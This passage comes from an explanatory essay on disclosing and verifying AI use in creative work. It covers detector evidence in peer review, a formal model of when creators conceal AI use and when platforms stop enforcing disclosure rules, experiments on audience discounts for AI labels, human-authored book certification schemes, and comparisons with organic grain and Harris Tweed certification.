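Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore want the test to take the rule into account. The detector should weigh whether the work came from a process the rule permits or one it prohibits, and report how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. Saha and colleagues' error rates can illustrate the difference this makes if, among 1,000 reviews, people wrote 750 alone and 200 with AI polishing, while AI wrote 50. Under a rule that allows polishing, Pangram's "AI" label would pick out about 48 of the 50 offenders and 6 innocent reviewers, so one accusation in nine would be wrong. Under a total ban, the same reviews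 would include 250 offenders. Counting "mixed" labels as well, Pangram would catch about 100 of them and accuse nobody wrongly.

A detector's output should also be something an accused person can answer, unlike a bare "AI detected". Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's example of a better report gives a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting and includes a warning that the calibration is weak for reviews under 300 words. A reviewer accused over a 250-word review could cite that warning. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also want the detector to be able to return "insufficient evidence", and conference organizers to set the rate of false accusations they will tolerate before they see any cases, since afterwards they would be tempted to choose a rate that fits those cases.

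They distinguish four levels of evidence:

- the finished text alone
- the text with a structured disclosure that names the task, the tool, the stage and the person who checked the result
- the text with records from approved tools or other evidence of its origin
- a process that the venue has largely observed

The more evidence a venue has, the less it has to infer, and at the fourth level it can simply check the record. A disclosure narrows the question from how someone made the text to whether the text fits the process they described. If an author declares only grammar help and a detector flags nearly every passage, an editor can ask about that specific discrepancy.

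Conferences would have to create that evidence themselves. NeurIPS 2026 has taken a step by letting reviewers use only a model it has approved, and only on certain papers, which makes it possible to log how they use it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would add a series of responses, from a request for clarification to a human investigation to a penalty. Each would require stronger proof than the last, and a detector report alone would never be enough for a penalty. They concede that detailed records of how people work expose their thinking and, in peer review, confidential material, so a conference that logged reviewers' keystrokes would gain evidence but expose both.

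Nobody has tested this design yet. According to Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, no conference yet treats such logs as evidence within a stated procedure. The logs also cover only the approved tool, so a reviewer who opens a different chatbot at home leaves no entry. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest that model-like prose the logs don't explain would then point to unapproved software, but making that inference requires a detector, which is subject to all the errors in the table above.

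## When creators gain from disclosing

When journals ask authors to disclose AI use but seldom check, few comply. An illustrator selling a heron print faces much the same choice, because labeling it "AI-generated" puts off some buyers and lying may have no consequences. Without a reliable detector, a disclosure rule has to leave creators better off being honest than lying. That depends on how much the label lowers the work's value, how likely creators are to be caught, and how much they lose if caught.

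### The creator's choice

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a formal model of this choice on a platform such as YouTube, which keeps a share of the revenue its creators earn. Each creator makes one piece, by hand or with AI. A human-made piece earns 1, and everything else is measured against that. The model has five main quantities:

- v is the quality of the AI piece, meaning what it earns if nobody knows AI made it.
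- β is the chance of being caught.
- f is the audience discount, the fraction of its value that an AI piece keeps under an AI label. A higher f therefore means a milder discount.
- k is the trust discount, a further fraction that applies when the platform exposes AI use that the creator hid.
- p is the penalty for hiding it.

A creator who uses AI and discloses it earns fv. If she conceals it, there is a chance of 1 − β that nobody finds out and the piece earns its full value, v. Otherwise the audience learns that AI made the piece and that she hid this, so the piece earns only fkv and she pays the penalty. On average, concealment earns

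β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v.

The platform's commission takes the same share of both amounts, and the piece costs the same to make either way, so neither affects the choice. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for p shows that concealment stops paying once

p > v[(1 − β) − f(1 − βk)] / β.

If the right-hand side is negative, the creator does better by disclosing even with no penalty.

### How large the penalty must be

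Suppose AI pieces are as good as human ones (v = 1), a label halves their value (f = 0.5), and exposure removes a fifth of what remains (k = 0.8, the value in the paper's charts). The last column of the table applies the result to a print that would earn £40 if a person had drawn it.

| Chance of being caught (β) | Penalty needed (p) | For a £40 print |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | £9 |
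| 0.1 | 4.4 | £176 |
| 0.01 | 49 | Nearly £2,000 |

Wu and colleagues assume that β is above 1/2, so the last two rows use their formula outside the range they studied. The algebra for a single creator's choice still works for any β above zero.

When exposure is rare, the penalty has to be roughly the gain from concealment (here half a piece) divided by the chance of being caught. The trust discount hardly matters at this end of the table because it affects only the few creators who are caught.

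Taking down the offending piece is a weak penalty because the creator loses only what it would still have earned after exposure, which is 0.4 in this example. Concealment is then more profitable than disclosure whenever the chance of being caught is below 1 − f, or one half. Fines can be even weaker. Jose Farinango Muenala's fine for passing off imported jewellery as Native American was worth about 0.01 on this scale.

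Closing a seller's account can be a much more severe penalty. Suppose a seller hides her use of AI in 50 prints, each with an independent 1% chance of exposure. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 39%. Concealment earns her about 25 prints' worth of revenue more than disclosure would. The threat of closure therefore deters her if she would lose the revenue from at least 63 future prints. An established illustrator has that much to lose, but a seller who can open a new shop under another name does not.

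In the paper, β is the accuracy of the platform's detection software. But the formula doesn't depend on how AI use is discovered, so β can also include discovery through complaints, marks embedded by AI tools, sales records and requests for working files. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studies another way of exposing AI use, in online communities where people commission digital art and challenge artists to draw live if they suspect them of using AI.

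Suppose (the figures are invented) that a detector catches 20% of hidden AI pieces, complaints expose 5% and spot checks of working files expose 3%, all independently. Together they give a β of 26%, and the penalty needed is 1.3 pieces. If the detector stops working, β falls to about 8% and the penalty needed rises to 5.8 pieces. A marketplace could still impose this much larger penalty by withholding a few sales. If the detector had been the only source of exposure, no penalty would be enough.

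### What an AI label costs

The f of 0.5 in this example is a guess. Experiments give very different answers depending on what they measure.

Horton, White and Iyengar tested how people value art when its label changes. Columbia Business School reports that participants valued art labelled AI-generated 62% lower than art labelled human-made, which would put f at 0.38. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the bias persisted when the AI had only helped a human artist, so an illustrator who admits that software drew only the reeds may also lose money.

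The effect on fiction looks much smaller. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing that they believed came from a person, from AI, or from a person with AI's help. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty in several ways, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

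The best field evidence on how disclosure affects money, rather than ratings, comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that don't exist yet. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI-related projects with all others before and after that date, in a sample of 35,832. Relative to the others, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money after the rule and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. The two groups had followed similar trends in the previous year, which makes it more plausible that the rule caused the drop.

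The 39.8% probably averages in many projects that disclosed nothing, so those that did disclose may have lost more. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by keywords, and about 15% of the whole sample qualified, but only 6% of the projects after the rule disclosed any AI use. If backers were turning against AI in late 2023 anyway, though, the figure also includes some losses that the rule didn't cause.

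Creators lost more from disclosing when AI had produced most of the output or when the disclosure was very enthusiastic. They lost less when they explained in detail what the AI did, in a personal and honest tone. In a follow-up experiment, detailed explanations made readers see the creator as more competent and less likely to be exaggerating what the AI could do. A fair that gives its sellers a form with specific questions may therefore slightly reduce what they lose by disclosing.

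Disclosure also reduces trust in the creator. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives the drop as 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms that used it in advertisements and 20% for graphic designers. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which supports the model's assumption that k is below 1. But that extra loss affects a creator's decision only if she thinks exposure is fairly likely.

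Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that people's complaints about AI writing didn't affect what they paid. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew it was AI-generated. The story stopped at a cliffhanger, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read on, so participants had nothing to gain by understating or overstating their interest.

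Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents, about 1%, in what they would pay. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing showed no real difference. This is good evidence that people overstate their preference for human work, but it may understate the discount on AI prints at a market stall. The participants had already read half the story and wanted to know what happened, and they paid in private. Someone browsing prints has no story to finish, and may want to tell visitors who made the picture on the wall.

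For persuasive writing, labels seem to make no difference. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,500 Americans AI-written arguments on four policy topics, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) cites this as a reason to add other safeguards. Advocates therefore lose little by disclosing AI use, so a disclosure rule for such messages should be easy to follow, though it may not achieve much.

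The table applies the penalty formula to the three measured discounts, keeping v at 1 and k at 0.8. It makes the strong assumption that a lower rating or valuation means an equal loss of revenue.

| Measure | f | Penalty at β = 0.6 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of creative writing, Raj and colleagues | 0.94 | None | 0.4 | 6 |
| Funds raised on Kickstarter, Wang and Liang | 0.60 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 39 |
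| Value placed on art, Columbia Business School | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5.5 | 61 |

The same rule could therefore work for short stories and fail for pictures, even with the same chance of exposure. The lower rows seem to fit the heron print better, since visitors to a craft fair buy partly because of who is selling.

The audience discount may also shrink over time. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues that people will stop noticing AI labels as the labels become more common, just as they stopped noticing cookie banners. Creators would then lose little by disclosing, so compliance would improve, but the labels would no longer inform audiences.

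### Why a platform might stop enforcing the rule

In the model, the platform sets whatever penalty earns it the most. Audiences differ, with f spread evenly between 0 and 1. Creators whose audiences dislike AI tend to work by hand, and those whose audiences don't mind it tend to disclose. Creators in between are the most tempted to conceal. A stiff penalty deters them, and some return to working by hand. This benefits the platform as long as AI pieces earn no more than human ones. Once AI pieces earn considerably more, the penalty costs the platform money, because it discourages popular work or leads creators to label it.

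The paper's formulas show when the platform would drop its disclosure rule. With the values in its charts (β = 0.6, k = 0.8, a commission of 30% and a cost of 0.5 for a handmade piece), and assuming that AI halves the cost, the platform prefers a disclosure rule when v = 1, and a penalty of only 0.11 ends concealment. This is below the 0.23 in the earlier example because a creator who keeps half her value under a label can now choose to work by hand, and does, whereas someone who can't draw doesn't have that option. At v = 1.3 the penalty needed is 0.31. At about v = 1.36 the platform earns more by dropping the rule and labelling only what its software detects.

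A law could require the platform to keep the disclosure rule but might not make the platform enforce it. Without that requirement, the platform would hold the penalty at 0.31 while a growing share of creators concealed their AI use. At about v = 1.88 it would drop the penalty to zero, and the share who conceal would jump from 49% to 77%. Once AI content is good enough, a more accurate detector also reduces the platform's profit, so the platform no longer wants to catch them.

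Wu and colleagues conclude that a profit-seeking platform moves from strict deterrence to partial enforcement to no enforcement as AI improves. The change is abrupt when AI saves creators a lot of money and gradual when it saves them less. Creators as a group earn less with a disclosure rule than without one, even when the platform earns more.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that viewers never become suspicious. Once the penalty reaches zero in the model, nobody makes anything by hand, so every unlabelled piece is AI-made. Yet viewers still value those pieces in full, as though they were handmade. Real viewers would probably become suspicious eventually, and a platform that expected this would have a reason to enforce the rule for longer.

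The platform in the model also sells attention, so it has no stake in who made the work as long as people engage with it. An organiser whose visitors come for handmade goods loses its business if they stop believing the signs. Etsy tightened its AI rules in October 2026, after AI had become very good at making pictures. The model's prediction fits a video platform paid by advertisers better than it fits a craft marketplace.

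Wu and colleagues also assume that the detector is equally accurate on human and AI work, so at β = 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of human pieces, and that every honest maker who is flagged wins a free appeal. The best text detectors wrongly flag a far smaller share of human work, though they can miss many AI pieces. Because real appeals take time and can fail, strict enforcement would drive some people who work by hand off the platform, which is another reason to relax enforcement.

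The model holds β fixed as AI improves, but hidden AI use will probably get harder to expose as the work gets better. The penalty needed to sustain disclosure would then rise while the platform became less willing to impose it. A rule-maker who wants disclosure to last should therefore be wary of leaving the penalty to a company that profits from undisclosed work.

### Evasion on an art platform

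Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, compared creators' behaviour shortly before and after each of two rule changes on a digital art platform. The platform first made AI disclosure mandatory, then added a system that read files' metadata and labelled AI works automatically.

Mandatory disclosure initially reduced evasion. Once the platform introduced automatic labelling, evasion rose again because creators could predict what the system checked for and adapt. Unlabelled works also gained engagement and sales, apparently because audiences now took a missing label as a better sign that a person had made the work.

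A comparison like this can mix the effect of a rule with the effects of other changes around the same date, such as the release of a better image generator. Any measure of evasion will also miss the best-hidden AI works. But the pattern makes sense, and the deterrence formula can explain it if β represents what each creator believes about her own work.

Suppose the penalty equals the revenue from one piece, with f = 0.5 and k = 0.8 as before. Concealment then pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 31%. A creator who doesn't know how the platform checks might guess that her chance is one in three, and disclose. If she learns that it reads metadata, she can delete the metadata, and her chance of being caught falls nearly to zero. The average β may still rise because the system catches many more careless creators, even though β falls for anyone who wants to cheat.

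The extra sales of unlabelled works make this worse. Every honest or careless creator who gets a label makes unlabelled works look a little more trustworthy, and evaders get part of the benefit. If automatic labels lead buyers to pay 10% more for unlabelled works (an invented figure), the penalty needed at β = 0.1 rises from 4.4 pieces to 5.3.

Audiences may not always reward missing labels. Wu and colleagues cite a news experiment by Sietsema and others in which leaving misinformation unlabelled did not make it more credible. Those participants may have cared whether a story was true, while art buyers care who made the picture, which a missing AI label bears on more directly.

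The platform's mistake was probably to rely on a check that creators could anticipate and defeat. It can avoid this without keeping its rules secret by asking for the working files behind randomly chosen listings, as a fair organiser can. Creators would know the rule but not which pictures would be checked. They could still fake files for every picture, but that takes much more effort than deleting metadata.

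### Why silence doesn't expose liars

An old argument in economics holds that no penalty should be necessary, because disclosure by honest sellers will expose dishonest ones. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning that firms have an overriding incentive to disclose the quality of their products, since rational customers will assume the worst of any firm that doesn't.

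Suppose four illustrators at a fair drew all, most, some and none of their prints by hand, and that buyers who knew this would pay £40, £30, £20 and £10 respectively. If all four stay silent, buyers would pay the average, £25. The illustrator who drew everything is losing £15 a print, so she proves it and charges £40. Buyers now know that the remaining prints are worth £20 on average. The next illustrator therefore proves that he drew most of his and charges £30, which lowers the average to £15, and the third follows. Only the seller who drew nothing stays silent, and buyers correctly value his prints at £10. Economists call this unravelling.

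Unravelling requires that buyers can check what sellers tell them. If the fourth seller can also say "I drew all of these" and nobody can check, buyers have no reason to believe the first illustrator, and the price stays at £25. If £25 doesn't cover her time, she stops coming to the fair, and the average falls to £20. The honest sellers then leave first, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts.

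Even when sellers can prove a true claim, they may not disclose it if proof is expensive. If recording the work and having someone check it costs £12 a print, the first illustrator still gains by disclosing, because £40 less £12 is £28 and silence would bring £25. The second would have £18 left after paying for proof, but silence now brings £20, so he keeps quiet. Unravelling stops after one step, and a buyer can't tell whether a silent seller drew most of the prints or none.

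Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and often they don't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. When nutrition labels are voluntary, producers of healthier food tend to use them and others often don't, and making the labels mandatory shifts demand. If shoppers had already assumed the worst of unlabelled food, they would have learned nothing new from the mandatory labels.

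Audiences seem to assume that unlabelled work is human-made. In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 618 users of short videos content that was labelled as human-made, labelled as AI-generated or not labelled. The AI label reduced how much effort viewers thought had gone into the video. The human-made label did not raise perceived effort above the level for unlabelled videos, which suggests that viewers already took those to be human-made. If so, an animator would gain little from declaring her work human-made, and an AI user who disclosed nothing would get the same credit. The study measured perceived effort on video platforms rather than prices, and the assumption may weaken as AI videos become more common.

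Unravelling relies on honest sellers to prove their claims, whereas a mandatory disclosure rule requires a statement from AI users, who have the most to lose by making it. In the Grossman and Milgrom argument, the need for proof makes lying worse for the seller than telling the truth. Under a disclosure rule, the penalty has to be large enough to have the same effect.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* gives a simple condition for a "human-made" label to be informative to buyers. The extra price they pay for it must be more than it costs a human maker to get the label and less than it would cost an AI producer to get it falsely. The paper argues that these costs are inherently unequal, because an AI-made work can't carry the label without making its claim false. But a claim being false doesn't in itself make the label more expensive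 for a dishonest producer to get.

The expected cost of lying in a bare declaration is roughly the chance of being caught times everything the liar would lose. With a 1% chance and a £1,000 loss, that is £10 a print. The declaration can then separate honest sellers from liars if buyers pay £8 extra for a hand-drawn heron, but not if they pay £15. According to the paper, the premium for human work should grow as AI work becomes more common, so more sellers would lie unless the penalty or the chance of being caught grew with it.

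Asking for sketches and layered files makes lying more expensive, because a liar has to fake them. Suppose providing them takes an honest illustrator £3 of time per print, and faking them convincingly costs £30. If buyers pay £15 more for a print labelled as human-made, the label works, because only honest illustrators profit from using it. If a program learns to produce plausible layers for £2, lying becomes profitable too and the label stops working, even though honest illustrators still spend £3 of time per print.

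## Certifying that a work was made by people

A "human-made" mark shifts the job of labelling from AI users, who lose by it, to people who gain from it. Honest authors put the mark on their books, and readers can wonder why other books lack it. Most of these schemes use a certification mark, a trademark that others may use only if they meet its owner's conditions. The most developed schemes are for books.

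### What a missing mark tells a reader

Suppose a shop stocks 1,000 books, of which people wrote 600 and AI wrote 400. If a tenth of the human authors use the mark and nobody lies, every marked book was written by a person. But 940 books carry no mark, and 400 of those (43%) are AI-written, compared with 40% of the whole stock, so a missing mark is little evidence that AI wrote a book. If nine in ten human authors used the mark, 87% of the unmarked books would be AI-written, and a missing mark would be a good reason for suspicion.

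Two schemes run by writers' organizations cover only a small fraction of the millions of books on sale. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, launched its Human Authored scheme in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that over 1,400 authors had registered more than 2,000 books after almost six months. Its American counterpart, the Authors Guild, had certified 5,000 titles by more than 3,000 authors in a little over a year, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

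The British scheme also accepts only books published since 2020. The novelist Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, worries that some people will take his unmarked older books for AI work, although he published them before AI could write a novel. According to the scheme's FAQ, which he quotes, an unregistered book isn't presumed to be AI-made. That is fair for now, but it means that a missing mark can't be used to identify AI work.

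Low take-up also makes lies more damaging. If 40 of the shop's 400 AI books carried the mark alongside the 60 honest ones, 60% of marked books would be written by people, the same share as in the whole shop. With only four false marks, the share would be 94%. The mark is informative only if honest authors register at a much higher rate than dishonest ones.

### How the Authors Guild certifies a book

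The Guild opened its scheme to members in January 2025. In March 2026 it extended it to anyone whose book is published in the United States, and said publishers would be able to buy certifications in batches. An author goes through these steps, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*:

1. The Guild establishes who the author is. Non-members send identity documents to Veriff, an outside verification company, and the Guild verifies members when they join.
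2. The author signs a licence agreement for the title, which includes a warranty (a legally binding promise) that the text is human-authored. Every co-author has to sign before any of them can use the mark.
3. Non-members pay $10 a title. Members pay nothing.
4. The Guild gives the title its own registration number and lists it in a public database.
5. The author can then put the mark on the cover, the copyright page and any advertising for that title.

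Authors can register only ten titles a year without special permission, according to the Authors Guild's launch announcement.

These steps are a decent defence against spam. Getting the mark on 200 generated books a year would take $2,000 and 20 people with identity documents. Identity checks also make it harder for an expelled author to return under a new pen name. But someone who generates three novels a year under their own name passes every step.

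Nobody at the Guild reads the book, so the database entry only repeats the author's statement. Literary Hub told its readers that authors "submit their work for third party verification", but the third party checks only the author's identity. People who see the logo on a back cover are likely to make the same mistake.

### How much AI help the mark allows

Under the Guild's definition, one or more people must have written all of the book's text, except for a "de minimis" (trifling) amount that AI may have generated or changed. Authors may use spelling and grammar tools that correct individual words, but they may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. AI may suggest the title or compile the index, but the usage guidelines prohibit putting the mark on an AI-generated cover.

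At the March launch, the Authors Guild's certification terms expressly allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. The Guild deleted both words after authors objected that a detailed AI outline could replace much of the creative work, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts AI outlining only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of the mark, even if no AI text appears in the book.

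If an author uses AI to plot her novel but writes every sentence herself, her warranty seems to be true under the definition. The Guild could say she had ignored the spirit of the scheme, but it would struggle to prove a breach in court.

The Writers' Union of Canada opened its own "Human Authored" scheme in November 2026, in partnership with the American and British organisations. It lets writers use AI for brainstorming, outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text, according to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The British scheme also allows brainstorming, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. A reader who sees "Human Authored" on two books therefore can't tell from the label whether a chatbot could have devised the plot of either one.

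Honest authors may also find it hard to know whether they qualify. A reader commenting on publishing journalist Jane Friedman's article about the scheme described a manuscript that had been in progress for years. The author of such a book may not know whether AI fixed a sentence in the third draft or whether the first editor used it. The Canadian union won't advise authors on whether their books qualify, because the declaration depends on what they know about their own process.

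### The honour system and its critics

The Authors Guild doesn't test books because, it says, it knows of no truly reliable way to do so, though it may buy detection software if that changes. In October 2026, its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* still warned about "imperfect AI detectors."

This reason is weaker than it was when the scheme began. Pangram rarely flags human prose now, and a whole book gives it plenty of text to work with. The Guild could scan every book and ask for drafts when one was flagged, without refusing anybody based on a score alone. But a detector can't apply the Guild's definition. It won't find an AI plot that a person has written up, and it is least reliable on the mixtures of human and AI prose where the meaning of "trifling" would be in dispute.

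The Guild responds to the criticism that this is an honour system by arguing that publishing already depends on self-certification. Authors promise in their contracts that a book is their own original work. Publishers don't verify this before signing and instead rely on the author's liability if the promise turns out to be false.

In Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, adds that most authors are honest and that few would risk "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in liability for a logo. She also points out that nobody has to apply, which I think is her best argument. Under a compulsory disclosure rule, an author who used AI must either admit it or lie, but under a voluntary scheme they can leave the book unregistered.

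Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who use some AI and don't admit it, or who think their own use is acceptable. She talked to small presses that scan manuscripts with Pangram, and her hunch is that between 25 and 50% of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Such authors have a reason to want the mark and could persuade themselves that they qualify.

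*Dear Author, Are You Human?*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, calls honour-system marks deceptive by nature because the public will assume that somebody has checked. The comparison with publishing contracts doesn't answer this objection, because a publisher has read the contract and knows it is relying on a promise, whereas a reader has seen only a logo.

Rasenberger compared the mark to familiar ones such as Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. The comparison is awkward for the Guild. Energy Star used to rely largely on manufacturers' own reports. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented 20 products and obtained the label for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began requiring tests by accredited laboratories. Laboratories can measure a fridge's electricity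 use without knowing who made it, but the Guild's mark certifies who made the work.

John Degen of the Writers' Union of Canada rejects the demand for proof. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), he calls the logo on his own crime novel a promise to the reader, and says he has years of drafts but no interest in a contest to prove he is human. He also notes that many of the public accusations so far have been against emerging authors of colour. A promise like his means a lot to readers who know the author, but when the author is unknown, the mark adds only a verified name and the threat of legal action.

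### Enforcing the mark

According to the Guild, an author who registers an AI-written book breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may be defrauding consumers. Writer Beware quotes a clause that requires an author whose book fails to meet the conditions to stop using the mark and, if the Guild asks, to notify distributors and customers.

In its FAQ, announcements and *Human Authored Usage Guidelines*, the Authors Guild does not mention withdrawing any certificate or bringing any lawsuit. Perhaps nobody has lied, nobody has been caught, or the Guild has dealt with cases privately.

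Enforcement is straightforward against people who copy the logo without registering, because anyone can search the database and find that the book isn't there. According to Business Companion, a guidance site for traders, they would also be breaking British consumer law, since the 2024 Act bans businesses from displaying a trust mark without authorisation. But an author who lied to get the mark is in the database and has a licence. To act against her, the Guild needs evidence of how she wrote the book, and the scheme doesn't require her to keep any.

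Money also limits the Guild's ability to sue. Rasenberger told Friedman that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the identity check costs about $2 a person. If that leaves $8 from a $10 fee, the Guild needs 12,500 paid registrations to fund one $100,000 case, before it pays for staff or software. When it opened the scheme to outsiders, it had certified 5,000 titles, all free for members. The Guild can still send warning letters and ask retailers to take books down, which is cheaper and probably enough to deter most people.

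The Guild can't ignore misuse, however, because under American trademark law, anyone harmed by a certification mark can ask to have it canceled if the owner doesn't control how people use it. The Guild's application to register the mark was pending in March 2026, and the Guild now describes the mark as registered.

The mark's low commercial value probably protects it from false claims for now. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books sell better, and if the mark doesn't increase sales, an author gains little by lying to get it. If readers start choosing books by the mark, more authors will seek it, both honestly and dishonestly.

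### Schemes that look at the work or the drafts

Other schemes have tried to check more, but two that Writer Beware has followed have faltered. Authortegrity planned to combine detectors, identity checks and early drafts, but counted a book as human-authored if a person had created at least half of it. Its app was on hold by January 2026. The Authenticity Initiative charged $50 a year for a seal based on a pledge, and had still not produced its promised catalogue.

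Verify My Writing charges up to $90 to scan a manuscript with the AI detector Pangram. Authors who score at least 95 out of 100 can download a certificate for another $10. The process doesn't depend on the author's honesty, but an author who scores lower can presumably rewrite the flagged passages and pay for another scan.

Books By People, a British company, certifies books through their publishers. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes its method as a mix of human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the publisher's editorial process. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its practices and AI policies and becomes a member, paying according to its turnover and the number of titles it wants certified. For each title, Books By People then does what it calls a short review of "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis". Approved books get a mark and a QR code that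 links to a public directory.

| Scheme | Who can register | What the organisation checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors Guild | Authors of books published in the US, and approved publishers | The author's identity |
| Society of Authors | Members, for text published since 2020 | Membership and a signed declaration |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for sole-authored text published since 2020 | Membership and a legal declaration |
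| Verify My Writing | Any author who pays | The finished text, with Pangram |
| Books By People | Publishers | The publisher's practices and each book's history |

Books By People is the only certifier that asks how a particular book was written, so its certificate should be the most reliable. How much more reliable depends on how thorough a "short review" is. A publisher's records are useful evidence because they are hard to invent afterwards. For example, an editor who received a rough chapter in February and a better one in June has dated emails that the author can't alter. But the publisher benefits from the mark, so it might not look very hard for reasons to lose it.

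The company says that the UK's Intellectual Property Office has examined and approved its regulations. In July 2026 the office had accepted them only provisionally and was waiting to see whether anyone objected, according to its *Trade Mark Journal* (2026). Even full approval would cover only the written rules, as the office doesn't inspect manuscripts.

None of these schemes would help the illustrator with the heron print. The Society of Authors hopes to extend its scheme to illustrated works. A picture book is eligible for the Canadian scheme, but the declaration covers only the book's words.

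### Counting organic grain

Farmers have been making claims about how their goods were produced for much longer. Corn grown with synthetic fertiliser can be indistinguishable from organic corn, and a clean pesticide test doesn't prove that a farmer followed the rules. American organic certification therefore concentrates on the farm. The farmer must keep prohibited substances off a field for three years before harvesting an organic crop from it, and must keep records for five years. A certifier accredited by the US Department of Agriculture visits every farm once a year. Certifiers also test samples for residues, but only have to test 5% of their farms.

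The most useful check for goods that look alike is a reconciliation of quantities, which inspectors call a mass balance. It rests on an identity:

opening stock + harvest + purchases = sales + closing stock + losses.

Suppose a farm has 500 acres certified for organic corn that yield about 120 bushels each, so it can harvest roughly 60,000 bushels. If it had no organic corn in storage, bought none and sold 90,000 bushels as organic, roughly 30,000 came from somewhere else. The inspector doesn't have to examine the corn, so the check will work just as well if conventional corn becomes even harder to tell from organic.

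Certification works only if somebody adds up all the sales. Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Missouri, sold more than $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017. According to federal prosecutors, he falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, and shops sold their meat as organic. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison.

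Constant had certified fields, so he could show buyers a genuine certificate. But a certificate showed only that a farm was organic, not how much grain it could supply, and buyers had no way of knowing how many others had seen the same one. Many of the brokers who handled grain needed no certification at all. Comparing his total sales with what his land could produce ought to have shown an enormous gap.

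Federal rules in force since March 2024 bring more of these traders into the system. They also require certifiers to reconcile quantities at the annual inspection and to make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the businesses they certify.

The Guild's scheme avoids one of these weaknesses. Because every title has its own number, an author can't use the certificate for one human-written book to sell ten generated ones. But the Guild has nothing to check an author's number of titles against. A farm's acreage limits its harvest, while the only comparable limit on a writer is time. Ten novels of 80,000 words come to 800,000 words a year, or about 2,200 a day, which some genre novelists do write. The yearly cap therefore catches only implausible output, and an author who writes one novel and generates another stays well below it.

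### Stamping Harris Tweed

The certification of Harris Tweed comes closer to checking each item. The Harris Tweed Act 1993, a British statute, reserves the name for cloth handwoven by islanders at their homes in the Outer Hebrides, from pure new wool dyed and spun there, and finished there. The Act set up the Harris Tweed Authority to protect the name. Its inspectors examine the cloth and stamp it with a trademark dating from 1910, an orb topped with a cross.

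This definition is enforceable for three reasons. It specifies physical acts and places, so a court doesn't have to decide what "handmade" suggests to shoppers, as courts did with vodka and bourbon. An inspector who visits a weaver's shed can see whether pedals or a motor drive the loom. The weavers work alone at home, but a handful of mills supply most of their yarn and take back the cloth for finishing, so the mills know roughly how much each weaver could have made.

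The definition of Harris Tweed has changed with technology. The yarn originally had to be spun by hand, but in 1934 the trade's association began to allow machine-spun yarn because hand-spinners couldn't keep up with demand. The cloth was still accurately described as "handwoven", but buyers who cared about the spinning could no longer rely on the name. The meaning of "Human Authored" could loosen in the same way if AI editing becomes as ordinary as spell-checking.

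Site visits are of little use for certifying books. An inspector in a novelist's study would find a laptop, which the novelist could use either to write or to prompt an AI. Visiting an illustrator or a recording studio would be a little more useful, because the inspector could see paper sketches, instruments and microphones, but their presence doesn't prove that anyone used them for a particular work.

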